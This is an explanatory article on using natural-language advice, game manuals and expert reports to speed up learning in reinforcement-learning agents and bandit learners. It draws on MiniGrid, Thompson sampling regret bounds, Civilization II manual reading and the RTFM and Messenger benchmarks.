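# Giving expert reports and natural-language advice to learned decision systems

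## What does it mean to give advice in words to a learned decision system?

A learned decision system is a computer program that chooses actions using a rule it learned from experience or data, rather than one a person wrote. Such systems play games, steer simulated robots and recommend drug doses. Many use reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, observes the result and shifts towards actions that brought more reward. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) wrote that this training requires millions or billions of interactions, and that the resulting systems often do badly on tasks only slightly different from the ones they trained on.

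Much of what these programs slowly discover is already in print. Game manuals explain the rules. In an expert report, a specialist describes a case or a domain and may end by recommending an action. Advice is text like this, which contains useful information about how to act or how the environment works but does not set the goal. Giving advice to a learned system means using such text to change the system's behaviour, preferably so that it needs fewer trials.

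The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker", a program whose behaviour people could improve "merely by making statements to it". The statements were to be in formal logic, and the program would deduce what to do from them. McCarthy argued that a program must be able to take in a piece of knowledge from outside before it has much hope of discovering it unaided. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020), the first advice-taking system was built in 1981, played cards and took advice as expressions in the programming language LISP.

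### The key, the door and the box

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds in which researchers test learners. In one task, an agent (the part of the program that acts) starts in a room with a key and a locked door. It has to find the key, unlock the door and pick up a box in the next room. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Unlock Pickup*, the reward is 0 for failure and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for success. An agent that picks up the box after using half its steps receives 0.55. It receives no reward for picking up the key or opening the door.

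The state is the full arrangement at one moment, including where the agent stands, what it carries, where the objects lie, and whether the door is locked. The agent usually sees only a seven-by-seven window of squares, called the observation. At each step it takes an action: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, or toggle (which opens a door). Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each situation.

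The return is the sum of the rewards in one attempt, or episode, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. With γ at 0.99 and a final reward close to 1, a state twenty steps from the box has a value of about 0.8 under a policy that takes the agent straight there, and almost 0 under one that makes it wander.

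Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates these action values from experience. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it adjusts one number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and what the agent has just experienced. Once the agent has reached the box a few times, value spreads backwards from the box to the doorway, and from there to the key. But if every estimate starts at zero, the bracket stays at zero and the agent learns nothing until it first picks up the box.

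### Why random exploration rarely reaches the box

The first success has to come from exploration. The usual method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. When all actions look equally good, this amounts to acting at random.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a "combination lock" to show how poorly random exploration can perform. At each step, the right action moves the agent along a chain and a wrong one ends the attempt. The only reward is at the end of the chain, and the chance of reaching it at random shrinks exponentially with the chain's length. If the key task worked this way, with six actions and a fifteen-step solution, a random agent would need 6^15 attempts on average, or about 470 billion.

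That figure exaggerates the difficulty, because in the real task the agent can undo a wrong turn, but measured results are still poor. *From Actions to Words* (2025) includes an agent that acts at random in an easier MiniGrid task, which only requires unlocking the door. Its success rate was 0.00 over 500 episodes, which averaged 70 steps. Learning algorithms have not done much better on the full task. In *Non-local Policy Optimization via Diversity-regularized Collaborative Exploration* (2020), the widely used algorithm PPO failed to solve it within a million steps. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) trained a DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, on the same task. Without help, its return stayed near zero throughout.

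Now suppose the agent is given the sentence "fetch the key before you go to the door", which names two milestones in order. If the agent can practise getting to the key, then from the key to the door, then from the door to the box, the fifteen-step lock splits into three legs of five steps. The expected number of attempts drops from 6^15 to 3 × 6^5, or about 23,000. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) describes a similar contrast. ε-greedy needs on the order of A^H samples, for A actions and H steps, when the only reward is at the goal of a grid, but it performs well when there are small "breadcrumb" rewards along the route.

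The sentence produces this saving only if the agent can link the word "key" to the object on the grid, which is called grounding, and if something in the training makes reaching the key count as progress.

How much advice saves also depends on the unadvised learner it is compared with. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), a diver crosses an N by N grid towards a chest in the far corner, not knowing which of two buttons means "right" in each square. Random pressing reaches the chest with probability (1/2)^N, so for N = 50 the diver needs about 1.1 quadrillion episodes on average. A diver who knows where the chest is and deliberately heads for it needs (N + 1)/2, or about 25. One sentence could give the chest's location, but it wouldn't account for the whole saving. A learner that systematically sought out unvisited squares would also need far fewer episodes than one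 that pressed at random, so an experiment that compares advice with a poor explorer will overstate the benefit of the advice.

### Three measures of benefit

Taylor and Stone's *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2009) surveyed methods that carry knowledge from one task to another, and its measures apply equally well to advice. Jumpstart is an improvement in performance before any learning in the task. A shorter time to threshold is a gain in sample efficiency, because the learner needs fewer interactions to reach a set level of performance. Higher asymptotic performance means a better final policy, a gain that remains after learning levels off. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later survey, kept all three measures.

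Each measure has a weakness, as Taylor and Stone pointed out. A better start does not measure the learning that follows. Time to a target depends on which target the experimenter picks, perhaps arbitrarily. Final performance is hard to judge when nobody can tell whether learning has finished. They also warned that a method may do better on some measures and worse on others, and the key task is a clear example.

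Kadkol and Wong had a language model write a policy for the task as eight sub-skills, such as locating the key and toggling the door. They then deliberately replaced one or two of the sub-skills with random actions and used this flawed advice to give a DQN a warm start, setting its initial parameters from the advice instead of at random. One version of the warm start trained the network on the advised actions, so the agent began by imitating them. The other, "value warmstart", estimated only how promising each situation was under the advised behaviour and gave every action in that situation the same initial value.

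When one sub-skill was spoiled, the imitating agent usually started high, collapsed to nearly zero between 500,000 and a million steps, and recovered to only about 0.4 to 0.7 by two million. The agent with the value warmstart began near zero, no better than a novice, but in most variants reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. Imitation gives the better start but is clearly worse on the other two measures.

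Faster learning can also be hard to distinguish from a better final policy. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) gave agents in several key-and-door tasks facts such as "key opens door", stored in a knowledge graph (a list of typed relations between things). On the smallest grid, extra rewards derived from these facts raised the area under the learning curve from 0.39 to 0.65. The benefit was mainly speed, since 21 of 30 agents eventually learned the task without the rewards, compared with 29 of 30 with them. On a slightly larger grid, the unaided agents hardly ever learned the task within the 120,000 steps allowed. The knowledge seems to improve the final policy there, but the unaided agents might have caught up with more training, in which case the benefit would again have been speed.

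Taylor and Stone distinguished studies that count the effort of acquiring the knowledge from studies that treat that effort as already spent. Turning written advice into something usable also takes effort, which is easy to overlook because the manual already exists. Kadkol and Wong's value warmstart used 200 episodes of demonstrations and 200 further episodes before ordinary training began, and on a harder variant of the task they had to correct the language model about six times before its policy worked.

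### What the text is about

Text can help with the key-and-door task in different ways, depending on what the text is about. "A key opens the door of its own colour" describes how the world works. "Fetch the key before you go to the door" recommends what to do. "Going to the door empty-handed was a waste of time" evaluates how well the agent did.

A description of the world leaves the most work to the learner, which has to combine the fact with the goal and derive a plan, but the fact survives a change of goal. If the box is moved into the first room, the recommendation to fetch the key becomes a detour, while keys still open doors. McCarthy weighed the same trade-off in 1959. Imperative sentences are quick to carry out and require no earlier knowledge, whereas declarative sentences can draw on knowledge the program already has and have consequences beyond the case at hand. McCarthy preferred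 declaratives, which made sense for a program that reasons in logic. A reinforcement learner that starts from nothing has no earlier knowledge to combine with a fact, so a recommendation is probably easier for it to use.

A verdict can come only after the agent has acted, and Najar and Chetouani's classification reflects this timing. General advice can be understood on its own, and a person can supply it before training starts. Contextual advice depends on the current situation, so a person has to give it during the task or while commenting on a recording. It may be guidance about the next action or feedback on a past one, and feedback may be evaluative ("that was wrong") or corrective ("you should have turned left"). They count all of these as advice but exclude demonstrations, because a demonstrator has to perform the task.

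Real documents mix these kinds. A specialist's report on a patient might describe the illness, criticise the treatment so far and recommend another.

### Advice and instructions that set the goal

MiniGrid agents also receive a line of text called the mission, for example "pick up the red box". The mission is about what to do, but it isn't advice. Luketina and colleagues distinguished the two. In language-conditional learning, language is part of the task itself, as when an instruction specifies the goal or the reward. In language-assisted learning, the text makes learning easier, but the agent could solve the task without it.

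A practical test of whether text is advice is to remove it. Without "fetch the key before you go to the door", the agent still faces the same problem with the same reward, and could solve it with enough trials. But if the far room held a red box and a blue one, and the mission specified which one earned the reward, an agent without the mission could only guess. When there is only one box, the mission is redundant. The documentation for a harder variant, the Farama Foundation's *Blocked Unlock Pickup*, notes that an agent can solve it without relying on language.

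The distinction between advice and instructions that set the goal matters for measurement because only advice has a natural baseline, the same learner without the text. Each of the three measures is a comparison with that baseline. A learner that never receives a goal-setting instruction is working on a different problem, so it can't serve as a baseline. The distinction is less clear for step-by-step instructions. Luketina and colleagues note that these are often unnecessary for solving the underlying task but still help by dividing it into parts, which effectively makes them advice. When Luketina and colleagues wrote, studies of goal-setting language outnumbered studies of language as assistance.

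### Where knowledge can enter the learner

Knowledge on any subject can enter a learner in four main places, and engineers used all of them long before anyone tried text. They encoded what they knew directly as features, rules, rewards or a controller. This hand-engineered knowledge is therefore the established alternative to advice in words.

| Entry point | Hand-engineered form | What the sentence about the key could become |
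|---|---|---|
| Input | A feature such as "carrying the key" | The sentence itself, read along with the observation |
| Reward | A bonus for each completed sub-task | A bonus for picking up the key before reaching the door |
| Initial policy | A hand-written controller for the agent to imitate at first | A warm start from behaviour that fetches the key first |
| Exploration | A rule that blocks pointless actions | Key-first behaviour in some of the exploratory steps |

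A text-conditioned policy, π(a|s, text), takes the text as input along with the current observation. This is the most direct way to give advice, but also the easiest for a learner to ignore. If the same sentence accompanies every episode, an untrained network receives it as a constant input, which carries no information about which action to take now. The network must either be trained with many different texts or be able to interpret language before this training begins.

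Reward shaping adds rewards during training to guide the learner, and designing them by hand is fiddly. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (2024) gave an agent in a key-and-door task a reward of 0.5 for each of two completed sub-tasks. Such bonuses can lead an agent to keep trying to pick things up and open things in the wrong places, so the paper added a penalty of 0.02 for doing that. One family of bonuses, potential-based shaping, is designed so that the best policy stays the same.

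An initial policy acts as a prior, a preference the learner has before any experience of its own. Its quality matters on a task with several stages. Kadkol and Wong wrote three controllers by hand for the key task and warm-started an agent from each. The crudest controller reacted only to the square directly ahead and couldn't put the stages in order, and the agent that started from it levelled off at a return near 0.1. The agents that started from the two better controllers began at about 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

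For exploration, the same researchers split the random share of ε-greedy, so that the agent acts at random with probability ε/2 and follows the advice with probability ε/2. As ε fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the share of actions that followed the advice fell from a quarter to one in forty. A rule that blocks actions is a stronger intervention, because it restricts the finished policy as well as the search for it. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) draws a slightly different distinction, between advice that changes the learner's preferences among actions and advice that overrides its output when it decides.

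Where knowledge enters a learned system can matter as much as the knowledge itself. On the smallest grid, the area under the unaided agent's learning curve was 0.39. Syed raised it to 0.43 by supplying the facts about keys and doors as input features, to 0.65 by turning them into rewards, and to 0.69 by using them to block actions. The features helped little because they repeated what the agent could already observe.

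## How many trials can a report save in principle?

In a simple enough setting, theorists can calculate the value of an expert report without running an experiment. The usual setting is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Its choices don't affect the situation it faces next, so it doesn't need to plan ahead. A doctor who picks one of eight drugs for each of a thousand similar patients faces roughly this problem, and an expert might report which drug is probably best.

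### Regret, entropy and mutual information

Regret is the total reward the learner misses by not choosing the best option every time. If the best drug cures 60% of patients and the doctor gives one that cures 50%, that choice adds 0.1 to expected regret.

Entropy measures how uncertain the learner is about which option is best. If P(a) is the probability that option a is the best one, then

H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

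where the sum runs over all the options. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. H is 0 when the learner is certain, and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K options are equally likely to be best.

The mutual information between the best option and a report is the average amount by which reading the report lowers this entropy. A particular report can make the learner less certain, for instance by contradicting a strong belief, but the average reduction is never negative. The reduction is zero if the report would read the same whichever option were best, however long or expert the report is.

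### The bound for Thompson sampling

The obvious way to use a report in Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, is to change the learner's prior over the possible payoffs. The rest of the method stays the same. In each round, the learner draws one possible world at random from its current beliefs, takes the option that would be best in that world, and updates its beliefs on the result by Bayes' rule. It therefore picks each option with the probability that it currently assigns to that option being best.

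Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved that if rewards lie within a range of 1, then over T rounds

expected regret ≤ √(½ · K · H · T)

The proof shows that the square of the learner's expected loss in any round is at most K/2 times the information that the round is expected to give about the best option. The learner therefore can't keep losing heavily without learning a lot, and there are only H nats to learn. The total loss is greatest if the learning is spread evenly over the T rounds. The loss per round is then √(½KH/T), which gives a bound of √(½KHT) on the total.

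With eight options, 1,000 rounds and no report, H is ln 8, or 2.08, and the bound is about 91. Suppose a report names one option and is right 70% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other seven. After reading it, the learner gives the named option a probability of 0.7 and each of the others about 0.043. H falls to 1.19 and the bound to about 69. The mutual information is the difference between the two entropies, just under 0.89 nats.

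This reduction in entropy can be converted into trials saved, because H and T enter the bound as a product. The bound guarantees an average loss of at most 0.091 per round after 1,000 rounds without the report, and after about 574 with it. By this measure, the share of rounds saved equals the share of the original entropy that the report removes, here 43%.

| How often the report names the best option | Entropy left (nats) | Bound on regret over 1,000 rounds | Rounds needed for the same average guarantee |
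|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (chance) | 2.08 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 82 | 801 |
| 70% | 1.19 | 69 | 574 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 46 | 250 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 17 | 36 |

Improving a report saves more rounds when the report is already good. Raising its accuracy from 50% to 70% saves 227 rounds, and raising it from 70% to 90% saves 324.

Treating the report as a prior is also safer than always following it. A learner that always took the option named by the 70% report would choose wrongly every round in three cases out of ten. If a wrong option earns 0.3 less per round than the best one, the learner's expected regret is 90 over 1,000 rounds and 900 over 10,000. The regret bound for Thompson sampling with the same report rises only from 69 to 219, because it grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

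### Why 91 and 69 are not forecasts

Both figures are upper bounds, so the gap of 22 between them is not a predicted saving. The actual losses are probably much lower. In *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), the same two researchers simulated Thompson sampling with ten options over 1,000 rounds. Its average regret was 28.1, while the formula gives an upper bound of about 107.

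In that simulation, UCB1, a standard method, had an average regret of 130.7. Information-directed sampling, which weighs the expected loss from each choice against what the choice would reveal, had 18.0. None of these learners had a report, and a report that greatly improved on UCB1's results might add little to an algorithm that explores better.

Much less is known about lower bounds on regret. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that for some priors no algorithm can get expected regret below √(KT)/20, which is about 4.5 in the eight-option example. But Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound that depends on the prior. Without one, we can show that a report lowers the upper bound on regret, but not how much regret it must save.

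The entropy formula also undervalues some reports. Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, pointed out that entropy can never exceed ln K, so an analysis that lets prior knowledge act only through entropy captures a limited part of the benefit. Prior knowledge can also reduce K, which needs to count only the options that might still be best. Suppose a completely reliable report narrows the best drug down to two candidates. That leaves 0.69 nats of entropy, more than the 0.52 left by a report that names a single drug with 90% accuracy. But the first report's bound is 26, compared with 46 for the second, because it rules out six drugs.

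Hao and colleagues extended this to shortlists that may omit the best option. If the chance of omission is ε, their bound includes a penalty proportional to εT, where T is the number of rounds, so a shortlist used for many rounds has to be very reliable. If a report names one option and is wrong 30% of the time, treating that option as a shortlist of one makes ε equal to 0.3, and the bound is useless.

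They also ran simulations in which each learner began with ten demonstrations by an expert. One learner used only the payoffs of the demonstrated choices, as if the expert had picked at random, and gained little however good the expert was. Another also took into account that an expert had chosen those options. Its regret fell substantially, and fell more when the expert was better. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the recommendation implicit in the choice, which a written report can state outright.

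All of this assumes that the 70% is accurate and that the learner knows it. The bound is an average over cases where the report is right and cases where it is wrong. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) shows that in individual cases with two options, regret can grow like √(T/p) when the prior gives the true state of the world only a small probability p. In the eight-option example, a wrong report cuts the probability of the best option from 0.125 to 0.043. If the same scaling applied there, worst-case regret would be about 1.7 times as high as with no report.

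### What an expert's results are worth

*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) includes mutual information directly in the bound. The expert knows the best option and always takes it. The learner sees the expert's outcomes but not which option produced them.

In the offline setting, the learner receives a set of these outcomes before it starts. For each world it considers possible, it works out how probable the outcomes would be if they came from that world's best option, and it reweights its prior to match. If 80% of the expert's patients recover, for example, worlds in which even the best drug cures only 60% become less credible. Thompson sampling then starts from the revised prior, with

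expected regret ≤ C · √(T · (H − I))

Here H is the entropy before the learner sees the expert's data, I is the mutual information between those data and the best option, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. The proof applies Russo and Van Roy's bound to the entropy left after the learner has seen the data, then averages over the data the expert might have produced. By definition, the average entropy left is H − I. The eight-option example fits this pattern, with C equal to 2 and H − I equal to 1.19.

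In the simultaneous setting, the learner and the expert both act in each round, and the learner can update its beliefs using either its own choice and result or the expert's outcome, but not both. It collects its own reward either way, so it chooses the source it expects to be more informative about which option is best. It simulates outcomes from both sources using its current beliefs, calculates how far each outcome would shift its probabilities for the best option, and learns from the source with the larger average shift. A further version also estimates how far to trust the expert.

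A learner can gain nothing from an expert's outcomes, even when the expert is perfect. Suppose the best drug cures 80% of patients in every possible world, and the worlds differ only in which label that drug carries. The expert's 80% cure rate then gives no information about the label, so I is zero. Jarne Ornia and colleagues simulated this with 500 possible worlds and 50 options. Starting from expert data did not reduce regret, and a learner that used only the expert's outcomes never improved. The learner that chose between sources consistently relied on its own experience.

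When the best option's outcomes instead varied from world to world, a learner given 2,000 expert outcomes in advance had almost no regret from the start. Choosing between sources in each round helped less. After 2,000 rounds, the learner that did this had 12% and 8% less regret than the two learners that stuck to one source. In an extreme case where the best option always produced the same outcome, five expert outcomes were enough to eliminate regret.

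These expert data are numerical outcomes, not prose. In the world of shuffled labels, such outcomes are worthless, whereas the sentence "use drug five" would be enough to choose the right drug. The proof should also hold for text, since it requires only that the learner can apply Bayes' rule to whatever it receives. But to do that with a report, the learner must know how probable the report would be in each possible world, which in practice requires it to understand language already.

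### The cost of learning to read

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) make this requirement an explicit assumption in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. They consider a learner that must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with S possibilities at each step, and calculate how the difficulty depends on the feedback. If the learner finds out only whether the whole sequence is right, the difficulty grows like S^L. If the feedback identifies the first wrong step, the difficulty grows like S × L. If the feedback also corrects that step, the difficulty grows like L, and if it gives the full solution, the difficulty is constant. For the fifteen-step lock with six actions, these come to about 470 billion, 90, 15 and 1, which are orders of magnitude rather than exact counts of attempts.

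All four results assume that the learner has what Xu and colleagues call a hypothesis verifier, a way to check whether any given theory of the task is consistent with the feedback. The results don't account for what it takes to acquire one.

Suppose the report on the eight drugs is a single word in an unknown language, which has a different word for each drug. If the learner considers every pairing of words and drugs equally likely, the mutual information between the word and the best drug is zero, and the bound stays at 91. There are 40,320 possible pairings, so learning the whole vocabulary takes 10.6 nats of information, about five times the 2.08 nats needed to identify the best drug. A learner with only one such problem to solve should ignore the report and try the drugs.

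Processing a report can't add information about the best option, but misreading it can lose some. If the learner correctly identifies the drug named by the 70% report only 80% of the time, and otherwise picks another at random, the mutual information falls from just under 0.89 nats to 0.56. The bound rises from 69 to 78, which removes about two-fifths of the report's improvement.

Learning to read is much more worthwhile when there are many tasks, because words keep their meanings while the best option changes. Suppose learning to read takes 20,000 rounds and each later report saves 426 rounds out of 1,000. The learner then breaks even after about 47 tasks.

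Measured break-even points vary widely. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2022), agents first learned to interpret advice and then used it on new tasks. Learning from the best form of advice was eight times as efficient as learning from demonstrations, and over 20 times as efficient as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. In a simulated maze, it took only four new environments to recover the initial effort of learning to interpret the advice. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the paper tested three new environments and concluded that recovering that effort might take many more. Agents that already understood one form of advice also learned new forms much more efficiently than agents starting from scratch, so learning to interpret advice can become easier as a learner's vocabulary grows.

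A system can learn to interpret advice without using trials, but it then needs other data. Najar and Chetouani describe systems that learn this before they use the advice on a task, from large collections of sentences paired with commands, or else from demonstrations. Other systems work out what the advice means from the rewards they receive during the task. They don't need the labelled data, but they need trials to learn the language as well as the task. *BabyAI* (2018), which introduced a set of grid worlds for studying how agents learn language, described the amount of data required as arguably the main obstacle to having a person teach them.

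A pretrained language model changes this calculation because it can already interpret text when the task begins. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) applies the idea to a live system that recommends users' comments. New comments have little or no feedback, so the system uses a language model to turn each comment's text into a Beta prior, a probability distribution over the comment's success rate. Thompson sampling then starts from this prior.

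## Can a system learn to read while it learns to act?

A learner without a pretrained language model can learn both how to act and what its manual means from the same rewards, because correctly understood advice should bring better results. Branavan, Silver and Barzilay tried this in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2012), using Civilization II, a strategy game in which players found cities, develop technologies and raise armies. Their program had the game's official manual, but nobody told it which sentences mattered.

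### From a sentence in the manual to a move in the game

In the game, a player controls about 18 units with about 15 possible actions each, which makes around 10^21 combinations per turn. That is far too many for a learner to try, so the program chose each unit's action separately. The manual has 2,083 sentences, and few of them are relevant to any one position.

The program used Monte-Carlo search, which plays simulated games from the current position to see how they turn out. At each turn it ran 500 simulations of 20 steps against the game's built-in opponent, then chose the actions with the best average outcome. Simulating complete games would have taken too long, so the outcome R was the ratio of the two players' scores after 20 steps.

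During the simulations, the program chose actions using an estimated action value, Q(s, a). The manual influenced this estimate. For each candidate action, a neural network went through three steps:

1. It picked a sentence. The probability of picking sentence y was proportional to exp(u · φ(y, s, a)). Here φ is a long list of features, most of which pair something in the game with something in the sentence, such as a river on the map with the word "river". The learned weights u set how much each pairing counts.
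2. It labelled each word in the sentence as describing an action, describing a state, or background. It based the label on the word itself, its part of speech and its grammatical links to other words. The manual advises players to "build your city on a plains or grassland square with a river". A correct labelling would mark "build" and "city" as action words, and "plains", "grassland" and "river" as state words.
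3. It estimated the action's value as Q(s, a) = w · f(s, a, y, z), where z is the labelling and w is another set of learned weights. The features f combine the game with the labelled words. One of them equals 1 when the candidate action is "irrigate" and the sentence contains "irrigate" as an action word.

After each simulation, the program compared its estimates with the outcome and corrected the weights, using a small learning rate α:

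w ← w + α (R − Q) f

The same error, R − Q, adjusted the weights that picked sentences and labelled words. If a simulation went better than estimated, the sentence used in the estimate became more likely to be picked in similar situations. For example, if simulations in which settlers irrigate land near a city tend to end with high scores, the program strengthens the link between the irrigate action and the word "irrigate", and sentences that recommend irrigation gain influence.

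The program learned to read only partly from game scores. A ready-made parser supplied the grammar, and 135 of the game's 256 text labels also appear in the manual, so the program could match some words from the start.

It also discarded all its weights after every turn and started from zero, because the game changes so much as it goes on. In a 100-turn game, it therefore learned to use the manual 100 times, using a million simulated steps. This is practical only with a fast simulator.

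### What the manual added

| Version of the program | Wins within 100 steps (200 games) | Wins in full games (100 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate, no text | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| Non-linear network, no text | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Same network as the full version, scrambled manual | 40.3% | not reported |
| Full version, real manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |

The 100-step test mostly measures speed, because an unfinished game doesn't count as a win. The built-in opponent, playing against itself, never won within 100 steps. All the learning versions found roughly the same plan, which was to build an army early and capture the opponent's cities. They lost about equally often, between 3.7% and 5.9% of the time. The manual seems to have helped the program carry out this plan faster.

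The real manual raised the win rate 27.6 percentage points above that of the best text-free version. The scrambled manual, which had the same words in random positions, raised it 14.2 points, about half as much. The remaining 13.4 points depended on how the words were arranged. With 200 games per version, this difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 23.

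Much of the benefit of the scrambled manual probably came from making the network larger, because even meaningless sentences gave it more internal units and features with which to fit the simulated scores. Scrambling may also have left some information intact, since a jumbled sentence that contains "irrigate" can still match the irrigate action. When the researchers removed the ready-made matches between game labels and words from the full version, its win rate fell only from 53.7% to 49.0%.

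The most commonly quoted result of this work is a win rate of over 78% in full games, which Branavan and colleagues reported in 2011 in a shorter paper with the same title. They used Freeciv, an open-source version of the game, which had a fault that sometimes crashed games midway. They first thought the crashes were random, but later found that losing games crashed more often. This removed losses from the count and raised every win rate.

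With the fault fixed, the full version's win rate fell from 78.8% to 65.4%. The best text-free version fell further, from 62.2% to 31.5%, presumably because a weaker player has more losing games that can crash. The manual's advantage therefore doubled, from about 17 points to 34. There are no full-game results with a scrambled manual, so we don't know how much of that advantage depended on the meaning of the text.

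It is less clear which part of the reading helped. A version that picked sentences but didn't label their words won 46.7% of the 100-step games, and one that labelled words at random won 44%. A version that labelled words without any grammatical information won 39.6%, about the same as with the scrambled manual. The seven-point difference between the version that only picked sentences and the full method could be due to chance, as the 2011 paper acknowledged.

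The text mattered only early in the game. When the program used the manual for the first 50 steps and the text-free network for the rest, it won 53.3% of games, almost exactly as many as with the manual throughout. Branavan and colleagues also mixed the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The network selected manual sentences 94.2% of the time in the first 25 steps, but only 71.8% over the whole game, compared with 50% expected by chance. They attribute this to the manual being written for beginners and having little advice about later stages.

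### Using descriptions in a new game

Civilization II has one set of rules and one manual, so success there can't show that a system would follow different text. A stricter test is to give a learner a description of a game it has never played. Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2017), in *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with small video games on a 16-by-16 grid. They showed people clips of the games and asked them to describe the objects, which produced sentences such as "Red scorpion that moves up and down". Fewer than 3% of the sentences recommended an action, and the rest described how the game world works.

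The model's central operation joins two vectors, or lists of numbers, to represent an object's square on the grid as [v_o; v_z]. The network learns v_o for each object and computes v_z from the object's description. In a new game, v_o starts out random because the object is unfamiliar, but v_z can already be useful. If the agent has learned to avoid things that "chase" the player, it can also avoid a creature it has never met when the creature's description contains that word.

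A value iteration network then does rough planning. It estimates the reward in each square and passes values to neighbouring squares, usually one to three times. The network does this before each move, not over many episodes as in Q-learning.

The agent learned one group of games and then continued learning on another. Each cell below gives the reward without descriptions, followed by the reward with them.

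| Training game → new game | Initial reward | Average reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends & Enemies → a faster version | 0.12 → 0.70 | 1.14 → 1.32 | 1.49 → 1.50 |
| Friends & Enemies → Freeway | −0.32 → −0.01 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.85 |
| Bomberman → Boulderchase | 3.77 → 5.37 | 9.84 → 11.17 | 12.22 → 12.08 |

The descriptions gave the agent a better start and a higher average, but made almost no difference to its final performance. Much of the improvement over learning from scratch came from the planner and the earlier practice. In Freeway, an ordinary DQN with no earlier practice averaged 0.22, while the planner with earlier practice averaged 0.59 without the descriptions and 0.73 with them.

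Text was also less useful without the planner. When Narasimhan and colleagues added descriptions to a pretrained DQN in Boulderchase, its initial reward fell from 3.77 to 3.44.

The researchers attached each description to the right object in advance, so the agent never had to work out which sentence was about which object. It did have to learn new words from scratch when it moved to a different game, because the two games' descriptions shared only about a fifth of their vocabulary.

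### New rules in every game

In *RTFM*, Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019) made memorising the rules useless by changing them in every game. In their benchmark, Read to Fight Monsters, the goal might be to defeat a team called the Order of the Forest. A short document lists each monster's team and which kinds of item beat which kinds of monster. The grid might contain a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer.

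To win, the agent has to look up the team, see that the goblin is on that team, notice that this goblin is a fire monster, look up what beats fire, fetch the fanatical sword and attack. A win earns 1 and any other result earns −1. There are more than two million possible sets of rules, and the test games use assignments that never appear in training.

The document in RTFM describes the rules, and a separate sentence states the goal, so the document resembles advice. But without the document an agent can only guess, because the rules apply to only one game and choosing the wrong fight ends it. RTFM therefore tests whether an agent can read, but it can't be used to measure how many trials reading saves.

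The authors' model, txt2π, lets the text and the grid modify each other:

V_grid = ReLU((1 + γ) × Conv(X) + β)

V_text = ReLU((1 + Γ) × (Wt + b) + B)

X represents the grid and t the text. Conv is a layer that detects local patterns on the grid, W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network computes γ and β from the text, so the text can strengthen or weaken each pattern detected on the grid. It computes Γ and B from the grid, so the grid can also strengthen or weaken parts of the text. The layer adds the two results.

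The full model stacks five of these layers. Before each one, it searches the document again using a summary of the previous layer's output, so the result of one lookup can guide the next.

On the simplest version of the game, with a small grid and stationary monsters, txt2π won 83% of games with new rules. Zhong and colleagues removed three parts of the model, one at a time: the search guided by the goal, the search guided by the grid, and the grid's effect on the text. Each reduced model won only 49%. These models had often learned which monster to attack but not which item to use, so they picked up an item at random, which wins about half the time.

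The full game was much harder because it has moving monsters, several monsters per team and more varied wording. A model trained on it directly won 23% of its training games. The researchers therefore added the complications one at a time, over about 250 million frames of experience. On the small grid, this raised the win rate to 65% in training and 55% under new rules. On a 10-by-10 grid, the figures were 61% and 43%. Human players can solve the game consistently.

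### Learning which symbol a word refers to

RTFM makes grounding easier because a goblin appears on the grid as the word "goblin". *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) introduces Messenger, a benchmark without this help, in which objects appear as arbitrary symbols. People wrote the descriptions in their own words, so the same symbol may be described as an "airplane", a "jet" or a "flying machine". The agent has to collect a message from one object and deliver it to another while avoiding an enemy. The manual identifies which object has which role, and the roles change between games.

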